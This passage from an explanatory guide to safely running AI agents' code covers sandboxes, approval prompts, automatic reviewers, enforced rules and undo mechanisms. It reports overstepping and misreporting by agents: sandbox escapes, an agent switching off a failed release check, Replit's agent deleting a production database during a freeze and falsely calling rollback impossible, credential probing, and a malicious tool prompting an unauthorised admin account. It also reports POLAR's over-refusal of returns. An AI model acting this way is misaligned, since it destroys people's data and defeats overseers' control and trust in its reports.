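Gemma's small gain in the main comparison could be due to chance. Without the return descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with ordinary calls, so a firm should check how well its tools are documented before switching to code. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and real tools may behave differently.

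The sandbox for such a program can be extremely short-lived. Varda and colleagues run each piece of code in an isolate, a compartment inside the software that Chrome uses to run JavaScript. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and can disappear after running one piece of code. In their example, the code has no internet access but can call a function that posts to a chat room. The harness carries out the call, and the message stays in the chat room after the isolate is gone.

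In Carey's higher-stakes example, the sandbox has no file system and blocks outside connections by default, but the code can make authenticated requests to Cloudflare. With the right permissions, it can change a live website's firewall rules, and the new rules stay in force until somebody changes them back. Code in a product described as having "no network access" can therefore still change live systems. The tools that the harness offers belong in $D_0$ along with the allowed domains.

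Some firms may be using this method without having chosen it, because code mode is on by default in all Cloudflare portals that connect agents to a company's MCP tools (Cloudflare, 2026). In this mode, the agent gets a single tool for running code instead of a list of every tool. Credentials stay out of the model's input, but the code can call all the tools behind the portal.

A log of tool calls also becomes less informative when agents call tools from code. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, counted 8,700 direct tool calls by Gemini 3.8 in 180 runs, all of which included an attack. Code execution made up 87.6% of these calls, and the count doesn't separate the operations within each piece of code. If a script calls the mail tool 100 times, a log of direct calls contains only one entry, for running the script. The harness should therefore also log each tool call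 the code makes.

Researchers disagree about whether this method makes attacks easier. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary tool calls on ten real MCP servers. The method used fewer tokens and less time, with similar results on most tasks. However, two of the four attacks tried with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worked only against the agent that wrote code. In one, a malicious tool led the agent to create an unauthorised administrator account. The code didn't have to escape its sandbox, because the agent had permission to create accounts. The paper recommends checking the code before it runs, and having a separate model inspect results and error messages before the agent sees them.

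Rai found no such increase in a small trial with one model. Injected instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with ordinary tool calls and 9.3% with code, a difference that could be due to chance. They never succeeded when another model first narrowed the selection to about two or three tools, mostly because the tool the attacker needed was no longer available. But a malicious tool description could manipulate the selecting model too, so Rai warns against using that model's choices to decide what the agent is allowed to do. A fixed list of tools for each job avoids this problem. For job (c), the list would contain only the shop's mail service.

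### What tight limits cost

Lampson acknowledged that a program may fail under confinement even if it works without it. Code from agents usually fails this way because packages or data are missing. The agent that installed Java to convert molecule names, for instance, would have been unable to continue without a network connection. Preparing packages in advance won't cover every task, since agents often need new ones partway through a session.

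The harness can instead fetch packages when the agent asks for them. Varda and colleagues describe a tool that reads a list of required packages, downloads them and bundles them with the code before it runs, so the sandbox never contacts the package site. The packages still contain strangers' code, but it runs under the same limits as the agent's. Restoring a saved workspace shortens the wait here too, from 30 seconds to two in an example from Cloudflare, which sells the service.

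Missing data can be worse than a missing package, because the code may run anyway. Suppose the shop wants delays measured in working days, which requires a list of public holidays. An agent that can't look them up may write the dates from memory and get one wrong. The harness should supply the list along with the orders, and the agent's instructions should require it to stop if data is missing. A person can check for invented data by looking for dates or figures written directly into the script.

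An agent may also look for a way around limits on what it can reach. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and writes that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to block. This risk is a reason to give the agent what its task needs, or an easy way to report that it can't finish, but not to open the network in general.

When a task needs the internet, Podala Narasimha sends the traffic through an inspecting proxy and requires approval. To reduce the number of approval requests, the shop can first run a new job on made-up orders with the network closed, and have the harness record every connection the code attempts. An employee then decides which connections the job needs and checks what else each destination can do. The harness may have to repeat the run several times, because a script that stops at its first blocked connection won't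 get to the next one. The employee shouldn't approve the whole list without checking it, because an injected instruction or a malicious package can also cause connection attempts.

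## Letting code change live systems

Until now the shop has kept its agent away from the live order system that staff and customers use, which engineers call production. Suppose the shop now wants the agent to change that system so that customers whose furniture is late see a new estimated date when they look up their order. The agent would need to add new code to the website and a new column to the order database.

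### From a test copy to every customer

Most software teams take a change through several stages instead of letting the agent log in to the live system and make it there. The stages are meant to catch most faults before they reach many customers.

| Stage | What happens | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The agent runs the new code in a sandbox on made-up orders | Crashes, and wrong dates in the cases somebody thought to include |
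| Patch | The agent opens a pull request, which shows every line it wants to add or remove | Changes nobody asked for, such as a deleted test |
| Automated checks | A separate server runs the project's tests on a clean machine | Missing packages, and older features that the new code breaks |
| Release to a few customers | About 50 people get the new page | Faults that only real orders trigger |
| Release to everyone | Staff watch for errors and complaints | Rare faults, and slowness under full load |

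The automated checks have to run somewhere the agent can't skip them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose release command failed a check, so it tried again with an option that turned the check off. An agent can't do this if the shop's release server refuses every change that hasn't passed the checks.

Releasing to a few customers limits the damage but can easily miss a fault. Suppose the new code gives a wrong date for one order in 1,000, perhaps those split over two deliveries. If 50 customers with one order each get the new page, the chance that at least one of them sees a wrong date is

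$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5%. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 orders, which is three months of trade for this shop. It would do better to run the code in the sandbox on a copy of last year's orders, without the addresses.

A small release also does little to contain a database mistake, because all customers share the same database. If the change accidentally deletes a column, everybody's orders lose that information, even though only 50 people have the new page. The shop can reduce this risk by adding the new column first and checking that the old website still works before any new code uses the column.

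### What a passed sandbox test leaves open

Passing in the sandbox shows that the code gave the expected answers on the orders it received. If none of the made-up orders has a blank arrival date, the test can't show how the code handles one. Fu and colleagues list verification with incomplete feedback as an open problem for agents that act through code.

A command can also do more damage on a live system than in a sandbox. A script that empties a table before refilling it is harmless on test data and can pass every test, but a crash between those two steps on the live database would leave the table empty.

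The tests only cover code that already exists. If the shop tests a script and then releases that same script, the test results still apply. But if it gives the agent a password for the live database because the agent did well in the sandbox, the agent will write new, untested code there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and that some agents change their behaviour during evaluation. The guidance, written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends sandbox tests before production, then a phased deployment that expands the agent's access only as continued evaluation supports it.

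### The deletion at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for customers. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown", as The Stack quotes him. A code freeze is a period when nobody may change the software. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry says he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The deleted database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

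When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, the agent called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. But "the rollback did work", he wrote. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Lemkin got the data back, but he might not have if he had believed the agent. After an accident like this, somebody should check the backups directly, because the agent's statement about them may be a guess.

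Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He wrote that Replit had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases over the weekend, and that staging environments, copies of a live system used to rehearse changes, would follow. He also said that existing backups could restore a whole project with one click. He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback systems and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

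With separate databases, an agent that is still developing an application connects to one filled with test data, so the same deletion command would delete only test records. Masad expected this to prevent such accidents "categorically", which is right while the agent is working in development. But a finished application still needs occasional changes to its live database, and a faulty change can delete data there. With separation, this risk arises at release, when a person and the automated checks have a chance to catch the fault.

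The freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin could have enforced it if he had been able to revoke the agent's write access to the database during the freeze.

### A near miss at Anthropic in 2026

A comparable case from 2026 caused no damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that during a long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of containers. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train models. An automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

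Both agents had permission to destroy work that other people depended on. At Replit the only safeguard was an instruction, whereas at Anthropic a separate program checked each command. Anthropic describes no other safeguard that would have stopped these commands if the program had missed them. It doesn't say what the task was or why Claude chose those commands, and it picked the story to recommend the program, so the case shows that such attempts happen but not how often.

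Anthropic's records of earlier incidents give more detail about causes. One agent, asked to "cancel my job", looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. It classes other actions as honest mistakes, such as when an agent takes a shared system for a test system. The public accounts of the Replit deletion fit either description. In either case, keeping the development agent away from the live database would have prevented the deletion.

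### Why a 93% approval rate is not an error rate

When an agent works directly on a live system, the usual safeguard is to ask a person to approve each risky action. Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure is 97%.

The 93% approval rate covers all prompts, and most of those are for harmless actions, so it doesn't show what share of the dangerous ones people miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are overeager and should be refused. A person who judged every action correctly would approve 98% of them. At a 93% approval rate, the 70 refused actions could include all 20 overeager ones or none of them.

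To measure how often people approve dangerous actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after more than 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own database may do better, but the low stakes don't as easily explain the decline over a session.

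The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused six. Having an equally inattentive person check the commands the reviewer allowed would therefore have blocked very few more.

Fewer prompts should help people pay attention. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce a thousand prompts to 160. If all 20 overeager actions still needed approval, they would make up one prompt in eight instead of one in fifty. In practice, some would run without a prompt inside the sandbox, where they can do less damage. Cursor, which sells another coding tool, reports that only a small share of actions needs its automatic reviewer, because allowlists and sandboxing already cover many commands.

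The size of the decision may also matter. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they checked them carefully, because they may have just wanted a different plan. It is still a reason to ask the shop's manager to approve one complete patch instead of 60 separate commands.

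### An automatic reviewer in the approver's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model decides whether each action may go ahead, based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from that model's input because they might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Anthropic also removes the text that tools return, which may contain injected instructions.

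The review starts with a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then examines only what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager ones.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

Applied to the 1,000 actions from before, the rates for both steps give

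$$20 \times 0.17 = 3.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 980 \times 0.004 \approx 3.9.$$

The reviewer lets about three overeager actions through and blocks about four harmless ones. Letting an overeager action through is the more serious error, because it could delete the order database. After a wrong block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user.

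The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, in which case two to six of the 20 would get through. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history, though the reviewer may treat it as permission. Such requests are common at work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running software systems, in which the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. At that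 rate, 16 of the 20 would go through. The test sought out the hardest cases, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use, just as 17% is a poor estimate for vague requests.

The same test found that many risky changes never reached the reviewer because the agent made them by editing project files. Auto mode allows such edits without review, on the grounds that people can inspect them later in the project's history. That works for the shop if a person reads the patch before release, but not if another program automatically applies every edited settings file to the live servers.

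Evidence from real use tentatively favours the reviewer. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and a model graded the harm.

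Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August 2026 it still advised users to review production changes themselves. This advice seems to conflict with the finding that testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if the person reviews one production change as a separate task, rather than as one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Anthropic reports no test of that kind of review, so its advantage over the automatic reviewer is plausible but unmeasured.

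Firms should check which mode Claude Code is running in. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against the software that November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and manual mode as the starting mode for runs without a user present.

### Rules the platform enforces

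Besides having reviewers judge whether an action is acceptable, a platform can bar agents from certain actions altogether. Podala Narasimha does this in his October 2026 design for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Every change to a Kubernetes system goes through a central server. In his design, that server rejects any request from an agent's account to delete a workload (an application running on the system) and returns an error message with instructions to open a pull request instead. It also rejects agents' requests to reduce a workload to zero copies, since that would stop the application too.

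The gateway in his design also checks the agent's requests, and the duplication is deliberate. The gateway knows more about the task, but the server's rule still holds if the agent finds a way around the gateway. What the agent may do without asking depends on the system:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Propose a change | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, and a person decides whether to accept it |
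| Make a change | Allowed | Allowed, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

An approval covers one exact request and expires, so the agent can't reuse permission to restart one application for restarting another.

Rules like these block only the actions they list. The published example covers two common types of workload. It would not have protected Lemkin's records, because deleting database rows isn't deleting a workload. A firm with long training jobs would have to extend it to cover them. An agent that can't delete an application might still replace it with a version that doesn't work. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can permit an unwise action, and that an agent under an attacker's influence could propose a subtly harmful patch.

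*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents to compare written rules with an enforced gate. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, they made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them all. In one of those steps, the agent OpenCode tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, but the gate still refused it seven times. Agents seldom tried to cross a boundary in these tests. The study's preset analysis was inconclusive for every comparison, so we can't tell from these counts how much safer a gate makes an agent.

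The shop can set the rules for the order database through database accounts. The agent gets an account for the test copy but none for the live database. The release server's account may add columns and update delivery dates but may not delete orders. If an accepted patch mistakenly tries to delete orders, the database will block the deletion.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

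The share of irreversible actions may understate the risk because it counts actions rather than jobs. If an agent edits files 124 times and then emails a customer, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every run of that job includes one. Anthropic also points out that the sample overrepresents long coding jobs with many small edits. Software work made up nearly half of the sample.

The figures for human involvement are upper limits because Claude's classifications sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic's checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved. The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, because they could see little of the customers' systems around each tool call. The riskiest groups of actions seem to include many security tests. The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early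 2026.

A person appeared to take part in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step, and it argues against laws that would require approval for every action. Anthropic would benefit from looser rules, though the results with the testers support it on this point. But a person who has time to stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file may not have time to stop a command that deletes a table, which may finish within a second.

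### What the government guidance asks for

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it produced with five other agencies. The document is stricter than the advice of companies that sell agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also says that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

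The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Requiring approval only for selected actions avoids some of the fatigue that Anthropic measured. But an agent may open dozens of outgoing connections in an hour, so approving each one would still be tiring. An allowlist would approve most of these automatically and leave only new destinations for a person to judge.

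The agencies also want operators to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and to keep agents from writing to logs at all. In one hypothetical example, somebody outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the deletion removes the record of what happened on the network.

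The guidance cites no measurements of how well its recommendations work, so it is more useful as a list of things to decide than as proof that a deployment is safe. Its limit to low-risk tasks, taken literally, would keep the shop's agent out of the live order system, which holds customers' names and addresses. The shop can still use the agent for the late-delivery page by having it work on made-up orders and propose a patch. An employee then reads the patch, and the release server applies it with its own account.

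## Making actions reversible

The checks on the late-delivery page all happen before the change takes effect. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts first and a person then judges the result, because it is often easier to see that an outcome is wrong than to find the mistake in the code. For example, a manager who can't read a database command can still see that an order page shows a delivery date in 1970.

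Letting an agent act and judging the result afterward is only safe if a bad result does limited harm. Patil and colleagues therefore combine an undo function with damage confinement, which limits the worst outcome of actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank account. The paper presents a design and an open-source prototype, but no measurements. Patil and colleagues also concede that judging the result isn't always best. They would judge a cake by tasting it rather than by checking its recipe, but for an audit report they might prefer to check the process.

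### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues begin with a user who changes her mind while an agent is working. They separate the agent's information, which is text in its history, from the state of the world. The harness can always rewind the history by deleting the most recent text, but the state of the world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

Rewinding one without the other can cause harm. If the harness cuts the history back to before job (c) sent its 100 emails, the agent has no record of them and may send them all again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

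Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the world:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file.
- An action $a$ is exactly reversible if another action $a^{-1}$ puts everything back, so that $a^{-1} \circ a = \mathrm{id}$, where id means that nothing has changed. Deleting a file reverses creating it.
- An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action makes the result acceptable. A traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee, for instance.
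- An action is irreversible if nothing makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

Actions that change nothing are sometimes called "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers also use that word for actions that change something only the first time they run, such as marking orders as delayed.

Zhai and colleagues then prove that if a user's new wishes conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it reveals little about agents. In practice, though, it means that a better tool can make an action more reversible, but a better model can't. For example, if the shop's mail service holds each message for an hour, the agent can cancel it completely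 during that hour.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task $T$:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible}}{\text{number of tools available for } T}$$

Suppose the agent in job (c) has four tools, which read a file, query a database, create a file and send an email. The ratio $\rho$ is 3/4, because only sending an email can't be exactly reversed. If the script reads one file, creates one and sends 100 emails, though, 100 of its 102 actions can't be exactly reversed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least a share $1-\rho$ of a run's actions will be hard to reverse, but the share can be smaller if the agent rarely uses the tools that take those actions. The ratio is useful for comparing sets of tools, but not for predicting what a run will do.

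### What counts as restored

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable. Somebody must have recorded the previous state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Their scale has five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do by default |
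|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time |
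| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Never act alone |

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because outsiders have received the content. For the shop, the right class depends on what the email contained. A correction mostly repairs a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help a customer whose address went to a stranger.

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers: 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By their classification, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can make irreversible changes. These figures describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them.

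MCP already lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi found such labels for 481 of the tools and converted them to their own classes. The results differed from the registry for 118 tools (24.5%), partly because the labels can't express compensation. If a harness required approval for tools classed R2 or higher and relied on the labels, it would skip approval for 20 tools that the registry puts in those classes and require it for 41 that the registry classes lower.

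The registry isn't a reliable standard either. AI helped to draft it. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Sufi rated one of the 31 tools in R1 as restorable and the other 30 as harder to undo.

The same action can also belong in different classes on different computers. In tests, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain text box after its tab was closed, but Safari could not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich text editor. A firm should therefore test whether "restorable" actions can be reversed on its own systems.

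### From saved copies to compensation

The simplest way to make a change reversible is to copy the file before writing to it. The harness saves a copy, confirms that it exists and only then allows the change. To undo the change, it restores the copy. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when the copy was missing, the edit moved to R4 and the harness withheld it.

Staging delays the change itself. Zhong, Liao and colleagues, in *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files:

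1. When the agent first opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate area, and the changes go into the copy.
2. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on the disk.
3. The agent works with the changed files as if they were the real ones, so it can build and test its program.
4. After each command, YoloFS lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
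5. The user commits the changes, which applies them to the real files, or discards them.

YoloFS catches changes made by any program. Zhong and colleagues found undo functions in Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, but these cover only edits made with the agent's own editing tools. They miss changes and deletions made by terminal commands, which caused 65% of the damage in the public reports the researchers collected.

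Discarding everything is wasteful if the agent made its mistake at command 40 of 60. YoloFS takes a snapshot after every operation, so the agent can return to the state after command 39. Unlike an ordinary rollback, YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned steps, so someone can still find out what went wrong.

In a database, a program can group its changes into a transaction and then either commit them all or abort, which leaves the earlier values in place. A script that empties a table before refilling it should do both steps in one transaction, so that a crash between them leaves the old table intact.

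GoEx can keep a transaction open until the user has seen the result. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait. It can also commit immediately and have a language model write a command to reverse the change. Because the model may get this wrong, GoEx first tries the change and its reversal on a small imitation of the database in a container. Not every tool can keep a transaction open. Waghmare and Sufi tested one for SQLite, a small database program, that commits every change before it returns a result, so a later abort could not undo it.

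STRATUS applies transactions to agents that repair cloud services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of repair steps and keeps a stack of the steps it takes, with the latest on top. It then decides whether to commit or abort based on a single number for the problem's severity. If it aborts, a separate undo agent reverts the steps. The description includes no results, so it doesn't show how often the undo works.

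When a job involves several companies, no single transaction can cover it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative for databases in 1987, the saga, in which each step has a compensating action. Suppose the shop's agent reserves a van for Tuesday, books a crew for that van and emails the customer the date. The supplier then reports another delay. The agent should compensate in reverse order:

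1. It emails the customer a correction.
2. It cancels the crew and pays the fee.
3. It cancels the van.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the van first and then crashed, the crew would turn up without a van. SagaLLM, which Kang and colleagues also describe, prepares the compensating actions while it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A compensating action can fail too, such as when the crew's company refuses to cancel, so the system has to alert someone when that happens.

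When a request changes, an agent doesn't always have to start over. Under a rule from Zhai and colleagues, it finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse, returns to the point just before that action, and plans again from there. In 144 runs per method on simulated tools, another model graded the results at an average of 3.07 out of 5 with the rule and 3.17 with starting over, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule discarded an average of 0.78 finished actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. But it used more tokens, about 137,000 compared with 117,000, so it saves work in the outside world but not computing costs.

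### Testing undo on files

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one task, a linter, a program that checks code for errors, deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, which showed it the changed files after each command, Claude Code reversed the damage itself in eight.

In the other three, Claude mistook the damage for part of the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it normal. YoloFS had only staged the changes, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice in a project that small than among the thousands of changes from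 a large build.

The researchers also used 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as a copy or a deletion, to measure how often the agent needs the user:

| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code without making it less successful. Codex did equally well with a sandbox and no staging, so these tasks don't show that staging is the only way to reduce interruptions. The simulated user allowed every request, so the figures measure how often an agent asks, not whether people answer well. Staging adds little delay. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, the only extra time was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

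Few systems have a comparable way to undo changes. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey concentrates on agents that keep state between sessions, and its counts are estimates. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed a large body of it.

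Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which show what happens without such mechanisms. In the 180 cases with a clear outcome, the damage was trivial to undo 31% of the time and took some effort 29% of the time. Users could not fully undo it in the remaining 40%. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share of all mistakes that users cannot fully undo is probably lower.

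### Refusing actions that have no undo

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for an undo before the agent acts. A person who knows the field first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for compensation than for exact reversal, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

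$$\phi = \min(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$$

POLAR refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if $\phi$ is below 0.80. It doesn't try out the sequence, so a mistake in the list can make an irreversible action look safe.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They planned 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models and fell with the two stronger ones. For the retailer, it fell with five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. POLAR often refused returns and exchanges there, though customers may be entitled to ask for them.

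On the airline tasks, with one of the weaker models, a version of POLAR that refused almost every change gained 0.087 in reward, while the full version gained 0.080. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that searching for an undo works better than refusing nearly everything. The reward also measures only whether the agent completed its tasks, so it doesn't show whether POLAR prevented harm. Much of a shop's ordinary business is irreversible, so irreversibility seems a better reason to ask a person than to refuse automatically.

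### Restoring a file can erase later work

Suppose the agent puts a wrong date in a file of delivery notes at ten o'clock, and a colleague adds a customer's phone number at eleven. If the shop restores the copy from before ten, the wrong date disappears, but so does the phone number.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the edit made after the agent's every time. Restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent did kept the later edit, but also kept the agent's mistake. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

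In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compares the two states would count this as a successful recovery. In Git, after a colleague had committed another change, the documented way of undoing the agent's change removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's in place.

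A database can avoid this by changing a value back only if it is still the one the agent wrote. If the agent changed the date for order 417 from 5 May to 12 May, the undo command would be:

```
UPDATE orders SET delivery = '2026-05-05'
WHERE id = 417 AND delivery = '2026-05-12';
```

If an employee has since entered 20 May, the command finds no matching row and changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi's version of this check preserved the later value in both of their test cases. They chose a few cases to expose particular problems, and none involved two people writing at the same time, so the tests show how undo can fail but not how often.

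### What the shop could take back

| Job | Class | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Average only | No change, until somebody acts on the figure | Correct the figure and tell whoever used it |
| (b) Average, files kept | Exactly reversible, if the harness saved the old files and nobody has used the new ones | Restore the old files |
| (c) One-off emails | Compensable if a date is wrong, irreversible if a message reveals another customer's details | Send corrections, or warn the people affected |
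| (d) Nightly emails | Reversible for the schedule; the emails are as in (c) | Remove the schedule, then correct each email |

With 100 emails a night, a mistake in job (d) that nobody notices for a week leaves 700 emails to correct. The shop can reduce this risk by staging the emails. The script prepares its list at two in the morning, and the mail service sends the messages at nine unless an employee cancels them. Cancelling before nine undoes everything. This helps only if somebody checks the list, and an unusual length is the easiest problem to spot. If the list has 900 names instead of about 100, the mail service can hold the messages until a person releases them.

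The late-delivery page becomes harder to reverse as people use it. On the first day, removing the new database column undoes the change exactly, but once staff have entered dates in the column, removing it also deletes those dates.

### Actions to stop beforehand

Undoing an action can't take back information that has already reached someone who shouldn't have it. Revoking a leaked password, for example, stops further use but doesn't recover what a thief has already copied. Staging can't undo the reading of a secret either, so YoloFS checks permissions before a file opens.

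Some disclosures look like harmless reading, such as a web request with private data in the address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for catching these on recordings of 2,158 runs with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats every request that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an allowlist. The rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that requires approval only for writing would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases involved web requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, approval requests rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused approval.

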